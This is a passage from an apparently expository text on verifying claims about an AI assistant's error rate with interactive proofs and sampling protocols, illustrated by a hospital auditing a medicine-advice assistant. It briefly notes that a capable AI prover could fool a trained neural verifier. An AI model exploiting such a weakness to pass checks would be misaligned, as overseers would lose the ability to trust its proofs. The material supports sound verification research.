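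The bound is looser than it needs to be. A more careful calculation shows that the group's rate can change by at most τ/β. It changes by this much when the populations differ only in questions inside the group that the assistant gets right in one population and wrong in the other.

| Group's share β | Bound 2τ/(β − τ) at τ = 0.02 | Sharp bound τ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 points | 4 points |
| 20% | 22 points | 10 points |
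| 5% | none | 40 points |

Even the sharp bound is of little use for the smallest group. If the assistant gets 10% of the group's generated questions wrong, it could be getting half of the real questions wrong. To keep the uncertainty to 5 percentage points, τ would have to be at most 0.0025. A generator that produces questions directly from the group avoids the division by β, but someone then has to show that it represents the group well.

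### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

A τ of 0.02 is optimistic for the generators that people now use to test chatbots. Most of the evidence concerns simulated users, language models instructed to play a person talking to an assistant. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each of 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations, they gave the simulator the real user's goal and had it hold its own conversation. A language model then described how each user behaved, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.

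They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how real and simulated users were distributed over the clusters. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and never exceeds the total variation distance. The best simulator scored 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. Two sets of real users with similar goals scored 0.028 and 0.020, so random variation and the clustering account for little of the gap. This suggests that τ is at least ten times the 0.02 assumed above. Some of the difference may come from the assistant, because the simulated users talked to a different model than the real users did.

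In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured total variation distance directly, on coarse features of about 1,000 real conversations and their simulated counterparts. Across seven simulators, the distance was 10% to 30% for what users were trying to do at each turn, and 23% to 92% for the kinds of personal information they revealed. These figures pool labels from many turns, so they aren't strict lower bounds on τ for whole conversations, but they are well above 2%. Giving the simulator a persona suited to the task, such as a newly diagnosed diabetic, made the personal information less realistic for all three models tested this way.

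The simulated users also tended to be easier to deal with than real ones. They gave more context and praise, and most made fewer writing mistakes. They were worse at reproducing what real users knew in conversations about general health, the closest to the hospital's case, than in most other areas.

A large τ removes the guarantee on the error rate, but the rate may still be right, because the assistant may fail equally often with both kinds of user. Two studies checked this on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks whose name is unrelated to the distance τ. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who took the user's part in 165 tasks. The gap in success rates, averaged over levels of task difficulty, was between 10 and 22 points for the simulators in the paper's main results. Separate groups of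 people differed from one another by 8 points on the same measure, so the best simulators were only slightly further from people than people were from each other. Overall, the simulators were too cooperative and made the assistant look more successful than it was with people.

The other study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), compared different groups of users. It used 18 shopping tasks, chosen so that an assistant succeeded with simulated users half the time on average. With people in the United States, the assistant succeeded 45% of the time, but the rate was 51% for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A certificate based on the simulated users would have been about right for the first group and 11 points too favourable for the second.

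The gaps at individual difficulty levels were larger, about 15 points on average, but they are probably exaggerated because the researchers chose tasks by sorting them on the outcome of only five simulated runs. If the assistant's true success rate on a task is 30%, it has a 17% chance of failing all five runs, which would make the task look impossible. People would then seem to do better on that task even if the simulation were perfect.

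Seshadri and colleagues also changed the simulator while keeping the assistant the same, and the success rate over all 115 shopping tasks rose from 67% to 76%. This nine-point change is more than twice the hospital's tolerance gap. A company allowed to choose the generator could therefore gain more from that choice than from falsifying scores, without breaking any rule of the protocol. Picking a more capable model doesn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that general ability did not reliably make a model a more faithful simulator, and they cite a similar 2025 finding by Naous and colleagues. Testing only whether the simulator follows its instructions, which *UserProxyBench* (2026) measures, doesn't solve it either.

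### Why a faithful generator is hard to certify

The company might offer to prove that its generator is faithful. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, use an argument from Chiesa and Gur to explain why such a proof saves little fresh data. Suppose the company claims that k kinds of question are equally common among patients. The auditor knows the only population that would make this claim true, so it can work out what an honest company would say and learns nothing from hearing it. The auditor still needs on the order of √k questions from patients, or about a thousand if there are a million kinds. A fixed generator creates the same difficulty, because it also specifies exactly what the real population would have to look like.

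The opposite claim takes far fewer samples to prove. Canonne and colleagues show that a verifier needs only a constant number of samples, however large k is, for a prover to convince it that a population is far from uniform. An adaptation of Goldwasser and colleagues' coin-tossing protocol shows how this is possible. Suppose a patients' group says that the generator is unrealistic. The auditor tosses a coin in private to decide whether to show the group a patient's question or a generated one, then asks which it is. If τ is 0.9, a good enough guesser is right 95% of the time. If τ is 0.1, nobody can be right more than 55% of the time. An auditor who requires 16 correct answers out of 20 will reach the wrong verdict less than 2% of the time in either case.

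The company can't use this game to prove that its generator is realistic, because it could simply guess badly on purpose.

Any check of the generator that is good enough for the hospital's purpose is also subject to the lower bound on fresh samples. Together with the certificate on generated questions, the check would amount to a protocol for verifying the error rate among real patients, and every such protocol needs on the order of 1/g² questions from them. But once someone has collected enough real questions to show that the generator is faithful, auditors can reuse it for other assistants and other criteria, as long as patients keep asking the same kinds of questions.

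## How much must the two sides communicate?

In the spot check, the auditor sends its sample of questions to the company, which returns a score for each one, so the reply grows as 1/g². Couteau and colleagues reduce this to about 1/g bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, by having the company report totals instead of individual scores. The auditor evaluates about as many answers as before, but the two sides need more rounds, where a round is one message from the auditor and one reply.

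### Checking a total without the list

The method comes from *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023), by Aaronson, Gur, Rajgopal and Rothblum. Both sides have the same ordered list of questions, and the company has already scored all of them.

1. The company states the total number of errors on the list. The auditor rejects the claim if this total implies a rate too far from the claimed one, as in the spot check.
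2. The auditor privately picks one question at random.
3. The company divides the list into two halves and states the number of errors in each. The auditor rejects if the two numbers don't add up to the previous total, or if either is negative or larger than the number of questions in its half.
4. The auditor says which half contains its question. They repeat step 3 on that half, and continue until only the chosen question remains.
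5. The auditor evaluates that question and rejects if its score differs from the company's.

Suppose there are eight questions and the assistant gets questions 2, 5, 6 and 8 wrong. The company claims a total of two errors instead of four. It has to split this total before it knows which question the auditor has picked, and it says that each half contains one error. That is true of the first half, but the second half contains three. The auditor has picked question 8, so it asks about the second half. The company says that questions 5 and 6 contain one error between them and that questions 7 and 8 contain none. When the auditor asks about the last pair, the company has to say that the assistant got question 8 right, and the auditor's own evaluation shows that it didn't.

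| Questions | Errors stated | True errors | Errors missing per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5–8 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 7–8 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the auditor had picked one of the first four questions, the company could have told the truth at every step. But it has to leave out two errors, so at least two of the eight possible picks (25%) expose it. Stating zero errors in the first half and two in the second carries the same 25% risk. Stating two and zero is worse for the company, because the first half has one error too many and the second has three too few, so at least four picks expose it. It can't state three and minus one, because the auditor rejects negative numbers.

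### Why the error survives each split

For any part I of the list, write |I| for the number of questions in it and e(I) for the stated number of errors minus the true number. If the company splits I into I₀ and I₁ and its numbers add up, then e(I) = e(I₀) + e(I₁). The auditor's question is equally likely to be anywhere in I, so it lies in I₀ with probability |I₀|/|I| and in I₁ with probability |I₁|/|I|. The expected error per question after the split is therefore

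(|I₀|/|I|) · e(I₀)/|I₀| + (|I₁|/|I|) · e(I₁)/|I₁| = e(I)/|I|.

The company can move the falsehood from one half to the other, but it can't change this average. The sizes of the halves cancel, so the argument also works when a list has an odd number of questions. At a single question, the error is −1, 0 or 1, and the auditor detects any nonzero error. The chance of detection is therefore at least the distance between the stated average and the true one, which was 0.25 in the example.

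We can also think of this as a spot check on a list that nobody writes out. If a company's cheating strategy is fixed, it determines the company's answer on every branch the auditor might follow. These answers make up a complete list of scores with the stated total, and the auditor checks one random entry.

A single pass rarely exposes a small falsehood, so the auditor repeats the process with new random picks. The company gains nothing by changing its story between passes, such as denying the error in question 8 on one pass and in question 5 on the next, because every pass starts from the same false total and carries at least the same risk of getting caught. With the stricter version of step 1, a company making a false claim must misstate the average by more than g/2, as in the spot check, so the auditor again needs 185 checks at g = 0.04.

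### How many bits this saves

The spot check's list of 21,900 yes-or-no scores takes up 21,900 bits, or 2.7 kilobytes. The splitting method, which we can call the tree check, needs 15 splits to get from 21,900 questions to one. At each split the company sends only one number, since the auditor can find the other by subtraction, and the numbers get shorter as the parts shrink. One pass takes about 122 bits, including the auditor's choices, so 185 passes take about 22,600 bits, slightly more than the list they were meant to replace.

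The auditor can reduce communication by running all the passes in parallel. Many of them go through the same large parts of the list, and the company needs to state the total for each of those parts only once. The guarantee still holds because the auditor's picks are independent of one another.

| Gap g | Full list of scores | Tree check, separate passes | Tree check, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
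| 0.04 | 2.7 kB | 2.8 kB | 1.1 kB |
| 0.01 | 44 kB | 18 kB | 6.5 kB |
| 0.001 | 4.4 MB | 330 kB | 110 kB |

The saving in communication becomes substantial for very precise claims. But at g = 0.001 the company has to evaluate 35 million answers, which takes far more work than sending a 4-megabyte file.

### Fewer rounds or fewer bits

The parties can use fewer rounds if the company divides each part into more than two blocks, but the company must then state more totals per round. In the protocol of Amir and colleagues, a table with n entries takes r rounds if each part has about n^(1/r) blocks. When Couteau and colleagues apply this protocol to a sample of about 1/g² questions, the number of bits grows as 1/g^(1+2/r). With two rounds, this is 1/g², the same as for the full list. It falls to 1/g^1.5 with four rounds and 1/g^1.2 with ten.

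The table below compares the protocols, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of entries in the full table of scores. The earlier protocols have no separate tolerance for honest errors, so for them g is the error to detect.

| Protocol | Verifier's evaluations | Honest prover's evaluations | Bits | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot check | 1/g | 1/g² | 1/g² | 1 |
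| Couteau and colleagues, one round | 1/g^(4/3) | 1/g² | 1/g^(4/3) | 1 |
| Couteau and colleagues, r rounds | 1/g | 1/g² | 1/g^(1+2/r) | r |
| Couteau and colleagues, many rounds | 1/g | 1/g² | 1/g | log(1/g) |
| Rothblum and colleagues, one round | n^(1/3)/g^(2/3) | at least n | n^(1/3)/g^(2/3) | 1 |
| Rothblum and colleagues, many rounds | 1/g | at least n | 1/g | log n |
| Amir and colleagues | 1/g | n^(1/r) · r³/g³ | n^(1/r) · r/g | r |

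The bits in the spot check's row cover only the company's reply. None of the rows includes the cost of sending the questions.

The protocols of Rothblum and colleagues had short messages, but the honest prover had to read the whole table. If a generator takes 256-bit seeds, the table has 2^256 entries, too many for any company to read. Amir and colleagues let the prover estimate the totals from samples, but their protocol still splits the full table, which takes 256 levels if each part is split in two. Couteau and colleagues draw the sample first and split only the sample, so the number of levels depends on g rather than the number of possible questions.

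Taking the sample first also makes the totals exact. In the protocol of Amir and colleagues, even an honest prover's estimates for the blocks don't quite add up to the previous total. The verifier has to allow a small discrepancy at every level, which a cheating prover can exploit. Amir and colleagues limit the allowance to g/(2r) per level, so that after r levels at least half of the original error remains for the verifier to find. A company that has scored the whole sample can add up its scores exactly, so the auditor can reject any discrepancy.

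The one-round protocol with short messages arranges the sample in a grid, which has about 783 rows of 28 for 21,900 questions. The auditor first shuffles the questions, which spreads the errors over the rows and makes it harder to hide a large falsehood in a few of them. The company states a total for each row, and the auditor checks some rows at random. The totals take up only about half a kilobyte, but to check one, the auditor has to evaluate all 28 answers in the row.

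At g = 0.04, 1/g^(4/3) is about three times 1/g. If the constants were the same, the hospital's auditor would save two kilobytes of communication but need about 45 hours of pharmacists' time instead of 15. The ordinary spot check also takes one round, so it is the better choice whenever reducing evaluations matters more than reducing communication.

For harder properties, having too few rounds can increase the required queries and bits much more. For the broad class that Rothblum and colleagues studied, using only about √n queries and bits takes many rounds. Their two-round protocol needs about n^(3/4), which for a million entries is about 32,000 instead of 1,000. They also proved that for some properties, every two-round protocol needs at least about √n queries and bits combined.

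A company might prefer to publish a single message without hearing from the auditor. Arnon and colleagues cite a lower bound by Gur and Rothblum for this case. The message length times the number of entries the auditor looks up must be at least on the order of 1/g², as long as the table is at least that large. An auditor who makes only about 1/g evaluations therefore has to read a message of at least about 1/g bits.

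### When short messages are worth having

When the auditor uses real patients' questions, the company's reply is a small part of the traffic. At 200 bytes each, the 21,900 questions take up 4.4 megabytes, about 1,600 times as much as the scores. If each comes with a 10-megabyte scan, the total is 219 gigabytes. The auditor has to send the questions and any scans whichever check it uses, so replacing the list of scores with totals reduces the traffic by less than 0.1%.

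When the questions come from a generator with a replayable seed, the scores make up nearly all of the traffic. The two random numbers that specify the sample take up only 64 bytes if each has 256 bits, while the scores for the 100,000 questions take up 12.5 kilobytes. The tree check reduces the total to about 1.7 kilobytes. Couteau and colleagues developed the shorter protocol for this saving, although they call it modest in the basic problem and minor for real-population data.

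Even with a generator, the full list has an advantage when several auditors share an audit set. Once the company has published its scores, the auditors don't need to contact it again, whereas in the tree check it has to respond live to each auditor's choices. An auditor with the full list can also count the errors on any subset of the questions, such as those about children's doses. The tree check needs a new total and new passes for each new subset.

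### What extra rounds cost

The extra rounds need no extra human evaluations. The honest company has every answer scored before it states the first total, and a program can then add up the stored scores. The auditor's pharmacists judge only the questions at the ends of the paths and can do so in one batch.

If both sides automate their messages and a round takes a tenth of a second, 15 rounds take a second and a half. If someone at the company has to approve every reply and each approval takes a working day, the same 15 rounds take three weeks. Running the 185 passes one after another would take 2,775 rounds, which is less than five minutes for programs but about eleven years with a person approving each reply. Couteau and colleagues' protocol for scorers who disagree runs the passes this way, so it is practical only if programs exchange the messages.

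Many rounds also give a company more chances to break off. A dishonest company can see the path narrowing towards a false score, claim a network failure and ask to start again. It could keep restarting until the path missed its false scores, so the auditor has to treat an unfinished pass as a rejection, or at least require the company to resume from the same point with the same totals. The company can't do this in the spot check, because it sends all its scores before the auditor picks any to recheck.

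### The open question for real-population data

Nobody has shown whether the auditor has to send all its questions. Couteau and colleagues leave open whether a protocol for a real population can use about 1/g² fresh samples and 1/g evaluations by the auditor while exchanging fewer than about 1/g² bits, if the encoding of the records is counted separately. Their lower bound covers only the number of questions the auditor must draw, so it doesn't rule this out. Such a protocol is hard to design because the company has to score the same questions that the auditor may later check. If the company scored questions from its own logs instead, the auditor's checks would no longer test the total the company stated.

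The original protocol in *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* combines short messages with a small number of real samples, but for a different kind of claim. Suppose patients ask some of 5,000 published questions more often than others, and the company claims that the assistant gets exactly 500 of the 5,000 wrong. The auditor observes about 50 questions that patients ask and follows the path to each. If the checks succeed, the assistant's true scores probably match some list with exactly 500 errors, except on questions that make up at most 4% of what patients ask. Even if the company's claim is true, the assistant's error rate among patients could be anything. It would be 100% if patients asked only the 500 questions that the assistant gets wrong.

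## What must the prover be able to do?

In the protocols so far, an honest company only has to score far more answers than the auditor can. A claim about a rate requires on the order of 1/g² evaluations. Other claims require a prover with different advantages. The company may have more ground truth, for instance because it employs more pharmacists. It may have a stronger kind of access. The auditor gets whatever questions patients happen to ask, while the company can invent a question, change one detail and have pharmacists judge both versions. (Learning theory calls a request for the label of a chosen input a membership query.) Or the company may have more computing power, enough to search billions of candidate models for the best one.

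Soundness must hold even against a cheating prover with unlimited amounts of all three. The protocol's designer decides how much the honest prover may have. In their 2018 work on testing populations, Chiesa and Gur let the honest prover know the whole population. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, instead require both parties to be efficient, meaning that their computing time and samples may grow only polynomially with the precision and with the complexity of the models. Without that requirement the problem becomes trivial, though no real company could follow the resulting protocol. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* that with an honest prover of unlimited power, the verifier needs only a constant number of labelled examples for any class of yes/no models.

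### A claim that no better model exists

These differences matter most in PAC verification, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced. Suppose the company also sells a filter that sends some questions to a pharmacist instead of the assistant, and the hospital wants assurance that no other setting of the filter would do much better.

Write L(h) for the error rate of a model h in the population, and L(H) for the lowest error rate that models in the class H can reach. At the end of the exchange, the verifier either rejects or outputs a model. Completeness requires that, with an honest prover, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a model h that satisfies

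L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

Soundness limits the probability that it outputs a model violating this inequality to δ.

The left side is easy to check, because the auditor can estimate one model's error rate from about 1/ε² labelled examples. The right side is harder because it concerns every model in the class, including those nobody has tried. If everyone knows that some model in the class makes no errors, then L(H) = 0, and the auditor only has to test the model the company proposes, however large the class is. Finding an error-free model without help would take at least about d/ε examples, where d is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the models in the class can label in every possible way, and it can be arbitrarily large.

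Claims of this form are also common in science. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a study reporting that no genetic variant on some chromosome is associated with a disease. This means that predicting the disease from any one of those variants is not much better than always giving the same prediction. PAC verification might test the claim with less data than repeating the whole study would require.

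### Hiding known answers among the questions

One of their protocols, query delegation, has the company's pharmacists label examples and catches false labels using examples whose labels the auditor already knows. Suppose the filter has 1,000 possible settings, ε = 0.04 and δ = 5%.

1. The auditor takes 369 random questions for which it already has a correct label, saying whether the question needed a pharmacist.
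2. It collects about 56,000 more questions without labels, shuffles all the questions together and sends them to the company.
3. The company's pharmacists label every question, and the company returns the labels.
4. The auditor rejects if any of the 369 labels it knows differs from the company's. Otherwise it tries all 1,000 settings on the returned labels and picks the one with the fewest errors.

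The known examples serve the same purpose as the random checks in the spot check, and the same calculation gives their number, k = 4 ln(2/δ)/ε. If the auditor doesn't reject, then probably at most ε/4 of the labels (1% here) are false.

The list is long enough that, if all its labels were correct, there would be a 97.5% chance that every setting's error rate on the list was within 1 point of its rate in the population. The false labels can shift each measured rate by at most 1 more point. So, with the same probability, each measured rate is off by at most 2 points, and the setting the auditor picks by comparing these rates is at most 4 points worse than the best.

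By the same kind of calculation, an auditor working alone would need about 13,200 labels, so the company's help reduces the auditor's labelling by a factor of 36. The company has to label about 56,400 questions, which would take one pharmacist more than two years at five minutes each. With a million settings, the company would have to label about 91,000, but the auditor would still need 369 because that number doesn't depend on the class.

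The auditor gets its labels before the company replies, unlike in the spot check. This helps an auditor who has some old cases with known outcomes but can't get labels for questions it chooses itself. Those cases must be a random sample of the population, and the company must not be able to recognise them.

The protocol also requires that unlabelled questions be easy to obtain and that the company be able to get a label for any question the auditor sends. The correct label must follow from the question alone, because neither step 4 nor the spot check allows for disagreement between pharmacists. The auditor searches over settings itself, so the protocol reduces the number of labels it needs but not its computing time.

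### Showing that every model in a class makes errors

Without those conditions, both parties may have only random labelled examples, though the company has more of them. The company then needs evidence that L(H) is high, which Goldwasser and colleagues call a certificate of loss.

Suppose a model warns a doctor whenever the level of a drug in a patient's blood is above a cut-off. The company points to a set A of patients with low levels who needed a warning, and a set B of patients with higher levels who did not. A cut-off low enough to give a warning for anyone in A also gives a false warning for everyone in B, so every cut-off is wrong about all of A or all of B. If each set makes up 6% of patients, no cut-off has an error rate below 6%. The auditor only has to check those two percentages.

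The certificate isn't tight. When the best cut-off has an error rate of 12%, the company can always find sets that prove every cut-off has an error rate of at least 6%, but it may not be able to prove a higher minimum. So the auditor can't tell whether a model with a 12% error rate is the best available or has twice the lowest possible error rate. The guarantee therefore weakens to L(h) ≤ 2L(H) + ε.

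For a single cut-off, checking the certificate takes about as many examples as finding a good cut-off. The certificate reduces the number of examples needed when there are d groups of patients, each with its own cut-off. This class has VC dimension d, because we can take one patient from each group and set the cut-offs to produce any pattern of warnings. The company sends 2d sets and states what share of patients each contains. Estimating all those shares would take on the order of d examples, but testing whether the list as a whole is right takes only about √d.

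Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, removed the factor of two for a related class, in which the model gives a warning if a reading falls in any of d ranges. The company divides the scale into about d/ε parts, each containing a share ε/d of the patients, and states how the labels are distributed over them. The auditor tests this description against its own examples and then works out the best ranges itself. The d ranges have 2d end points, and moving each one to the edge of a part changes the predictions for at most a share ε/d of patients. The coarse description therefore changes at most a share 2ε of predictions in total, and finer parts reduce this further. Testing a distribution over k parts takes about √k/ε² examples, so with k = d/ε the auditor needs about √d/ε^2.5.

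The table compares these protocols for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Learning without a prover takes about d/ε² labelled examples, or 1 million.

| Protocol | Verifier's labelled examples | Honest prover's labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off per group | √d/ε⁶ = 100 million | d³/ε⁴ = 10 quadrillion |
| d ranges | √d/ε^2.5 = 32,000 | d²/ε⁴ = 1 trillion |
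| Query delegation | 1/ε = 10 | d/ε² = 1 million |

In the first row, the verifier needs a hundred times as many examples as it would need to learn a model alone. With ε = 0.1, the protocol starts to save examples only at about 100 million groups. Goldwasser and colleagues believe that a better test could replace ε⁶ with ε², which would reduce the number of examples the verifier needs in the first row to 10,000.

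In the second row, the verifier needs about 30 times fewer examples, but the honest prover needs a million times more than an ordinary learner. That would take a trillion labelled patients, which is more than exist. Both protocols count as efficient because their exponents are fixed, but that is little evidence that a company could take part. These figures are upper bounds, though, and a better analysis might reduce them.

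Most training methods used in practice haven't been proven to find nearly the best model in a class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore also define a weaker guarantee, that the verified model is at most ε worse than what a named algorithm would produce on average. One of their examples is like stocking a hospital cabinet that has room for 400 of 800 medicines, where the loss is the chance that a random prescription isn't in stock. Choosing well without help takes about 400/ε² past prescriptions. With advice from an untrusted supplier, it takes about √400/ε², or 20 times fewer, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

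### How far the saving can go

Mutreja and Shafer also proved that a verifier with only random labelled examples needs at least about √d of them for any class of VC dimension d. The proof resembles the earlier one in which a company pretends that its population is different. It compares two populations over d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In one, each label is a fresh coin toss, so every model is wrong half the time and an honest prover can offer any of them. In the other, a hidden rule fixes the label of each input, and some model in the class makes no errors.

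A cheating prover in the second population can act as if the labels were coin tosses. The auditor can detect this only by seeing an input twice with different labels, which often happens with coin tosses but never under the hidden rule. By the birthday paradox, a repeat becomes likely only after about √d examples, or roughly 120 for d = 10,000. Until then, the auditor will accept a model that is wrong about half the time, even though a perfect one exists. In his lecture, Shafer gave a sharper bound, √d/ε², so the protocol for d ranges is within a factor of about 1/√ε of the best possible.

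Query delegation needs far fewer labels because it assumes that the input determines the label, which rules out the coin-toss population. Gur and colleagues make the same assumption, so their constant number of examples doesn't contradict the bound.

For some classes, even the square-root saving is impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one such class over about d² possible inputs by randomly selecting models that each answer yes to half of the inputs and no to the other half. The correct answer is always yes, so the best model is the one whose no answers fall on the inputs that occur least often. Suppose the only inputs that occur are the half to which some model answers yes. That model makes no errors, but the auditor's data are consistent with many different halves until it has seen about d examples, when inputs begin to repeat. Any two models in the class share at most three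 quarters of their yes inputs, so whichever model the auditor picks would be wrong at least a quarter of the time if the inputs that occur were another model's yes inputs.

Verifying this class therefore takes as many examples as learning it, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever access the prover has. The result assumes that the verifier must output a model from the class, and it allows no factor of two. The class is also artificial. For most classes that people use in practice, nobody knows where between √d and d the number of examples that verification needs lies.

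### A prover that can choose its inputs

Stronger access can help even if the prover's labels are no more accurate than the verifier's. Suppose each patient is described by 100 yes/no facts, and the correct label mostly follows a parity rule, meaning it depends on whether an odd or even number of facts in some unknown subset are true. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, and researchers widely believe that no efficient method can find the right one from random examples if some of the labels are noisy. Membership queries make finding it feasible, because the prover can change a single fact about a patient and see whether the label changes.

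Goldwasser and colleagues let an auditor who has only random examples delegate those queries to the company. The auditor then has to check the company's answers, which is difficult because its own examples are not the inputs it wants to ask about. It does so as follows.

1. The auditor picks one of the 100 facts in secret and flips it in each of a few labelled examples.
2. It combines the flipped examples into a much larger set of inputs and sends a description that hides which ones it started from.
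3. The company returns the label of every input in the set with the first fact flipped, then with the second fact flipped, and so on for all 100 facts.
4. In the batch where the company flips the secret fact, the auditor's original examples reappear. The auditor rejects if any of their labels is wrong.

The company doesn't know which of the 100 batches contains the known examples. If it falsifies more than a small share of any batch, it risks getting caught, and the auditor repeats the procedure until that risk is high. The auditor then uses the labels to list the parities that might fit, and estimates from its own examples how well each one fits. Listing a parity that doesn't fit is harmless, so the only danger is that false labels might keep the right one off the list.

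Suppose the auditor wants to find every parity that agrees with the labels at least 75% of the time, and accepts a 5% chance of error. Each round has at least a 1/800 chance of exposing a company that lies too much, so the auditor runs about 2,400 rounds with 16 examples each. The auditor needs about 38,000 random examples in all, while the company has to label about 16 billion inputs. This is feasible if a program supplies the labels, but impractical if each label takes a pharmacist's judgement.

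Gur and colleagues reduced the verifier's share so that it no longer depends on the number of facts. For rules that depend on only k of the facts, they also gave a protocol in which the verifier needs on the order of 2^k examples. For k = 5, that is about 32 examples, ignoring constants, whether there are a hundred facts or a million.

Another of their protocols covers a much broader class, the rules that shallow logic circuits can compute. Nobody knows how to learn these efficiently from random examples, even when the labels fit the class perfectly. But the verified model's error rate may exceed the best possible by a factor that grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of facts. If that factor were just the base-2 logarithm, it would be about 10 for 1,000 facts. A model that is wrong half the time would then meet the guarantee when the best model in the class is wrong 5% of the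 time.

All of these protocols assume that every combination of facts is equally common. That isn't true of real patients, since older people take more medicines and those medicines tend to be taken together. The results show that giving the prover stronger access can help a great deal, but a hospital couldn't apply these results to its own patients as they stand.

### When the prover's resources don't help

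Caro, Eisert and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing*, prove that in a wide variety of settings a limited verifier gains nothing from a prover without those limits. Their main case is quantum memory, which lets someone hold two copies of a quantum state and measure them together. Telling whether an unknown state is completely random (maximally mixed) or pure takes a constant number of copies with two-copy measurements, but on the order of √d copies when they are measured one at a time, where d is the dimension of the state. For 20 quantum bits, that is on the order of 1,000 copies.

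A prover with quantum memory could tell almost at once whether a state is pure or completely random, but it can't pass that advantage on to the verifier through classical messages. Chiesa and Gur's argument about uniform populations suggests why. There is only one completely random state, so the verifier could write an honest prover's messages about it without the prover's help. A prover trying to pass off a pure state as random would send the same messages, so the verifier would have to rely on its own measurements.

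This reasoning limits how many measurements or samples the verifier can save, but not how much computing, because working out an honest prover's messages might take an enormous amount of time. The parity protocol is therefore consistent with this limit. A modest number of random examples already contains enough information to identify the right parity, and the prover saves the verifier the search through 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. Caro and colleagues' result also depends on the kind of communication. If the two sides can exchange quantum states, the verifier can gain a large advantage in several of the same kinds of problem.

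In an ordinary evaluation, too, the company's report can reduce the number of samples or labels the auditor needs only if it contains something the auditor couldn't have predicted, such as the labels for 56,000 particular questions.

### Models trained to prove their answers

In all these protocols, people design the procedure that an honest prover follows. A model might instead learn to act as the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues propose training "Self-Proving" models, which answer a question and then prove to a fixed verification algorithm that the answer is correct.

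Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows what such a proof can look like. A model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 answers 21 and adds that 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the right-hand side, which equals 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. If the model had answered 7, which also divides both numbers, it couldn't have found a matching equation, because adding or subtracting multiples of 1,071 and 462 always gives a multiple of 21.

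The guarantee has two parts. The first is that, for inputs drawn from a stated population, the model gives a correct answer and a valid proof with high probability. This is an average-case guarantee, like an accuracy figure, and it may fail if the inputs come from a different population. The second part, soundness, is a worst-case guarantee that holds for every input. No model, however it was trained, has more than a small chance of making the verifier accept a wrong answer.

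Suppose a model proves its answers 90% of the time. A user who sends it unusual inputs may get valid proofs for only 50% of them, but can still rely on those answers and send the other questions to someone else. The hospital can't tell from a verified error rate of 10% which of its assistant's answers are wrong. Amit and colleagues' approach would be better for the hospital, but it needs an algorithm that can check a proof of correctness. Such algorithms exist for divisors but not for advice about medicines, where the only standard is a pharmacist's judgement.

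*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies exchanges in which the verifier is also a neural network. This could extend the method to tasks for which nobody can write a checking algorithm, but it weakens soundness. The proof for a fixed verifier covers every possible prover, whereas we know only how a trained verifier performed against the provers it faced in training and testing. A more capable prover might find an argument that fools it. The paper suggests combining the approach with other plausible assumptions, such as that the verifier can look inside the prover's model or simulate it.

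## What can be verified when the two sides score outputs differently?

The spot check's rule of rejecting at the first mismatch doesn't work when honest scorers sometimes disagree. If the company's and the auditor's pharmacists disagree on 1% of answers, an honest company passes all 185 of the hospital's checks only 16% of the time. If they disagree on 5%, its chance of passing is about 1 in 13,000.

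The auditor therefore has to count mismatches and reject the claim only if there are more than honest disagreement could explain. Couteau and colleagues work out this threshold and how many evaluations are needed.

### A limit on honest disagreement

The calculation assumes that each side fixes its scoring rule before the audit and that every score lies between 0 and 1. The two sides' scores may differ by any amount on at most a share ρ of the questions that patients ask, and by at most γ on all the others. So ρ allows for answers on which experts flatly disagree, and γ allows for small differences, such as scores of 0.80 and 0.85.

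The difference between the two scores is at most 1 on the share ρ and at most γ on the rest, so on average it is at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

The mean mismatch κ is 0.069 when ρ = 0.02 and γ = 0.05. Yes-or-no labels either match or differ by 1, so γ is zero and κ is the share of answers on which the two sides disagree.

The claim concerns the error rate that the company's own scorers would find, but the auditor sees only its own scorers' verdicts. The two error rates can differ by up to κ. If the claim is within a of the company's rate, it may be as far as a + κ from the auditor's. If the claim is wrong by more than r, it may still be only just over r − κ from the auditor's rate. The difference between these distances is the usable gap:

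η = (r − κ) − (a + κ) = g − 2κ.

At the hospital's gap of 4 points, η is positive only if the pharmacists disagree on fewer than 2% of answers.

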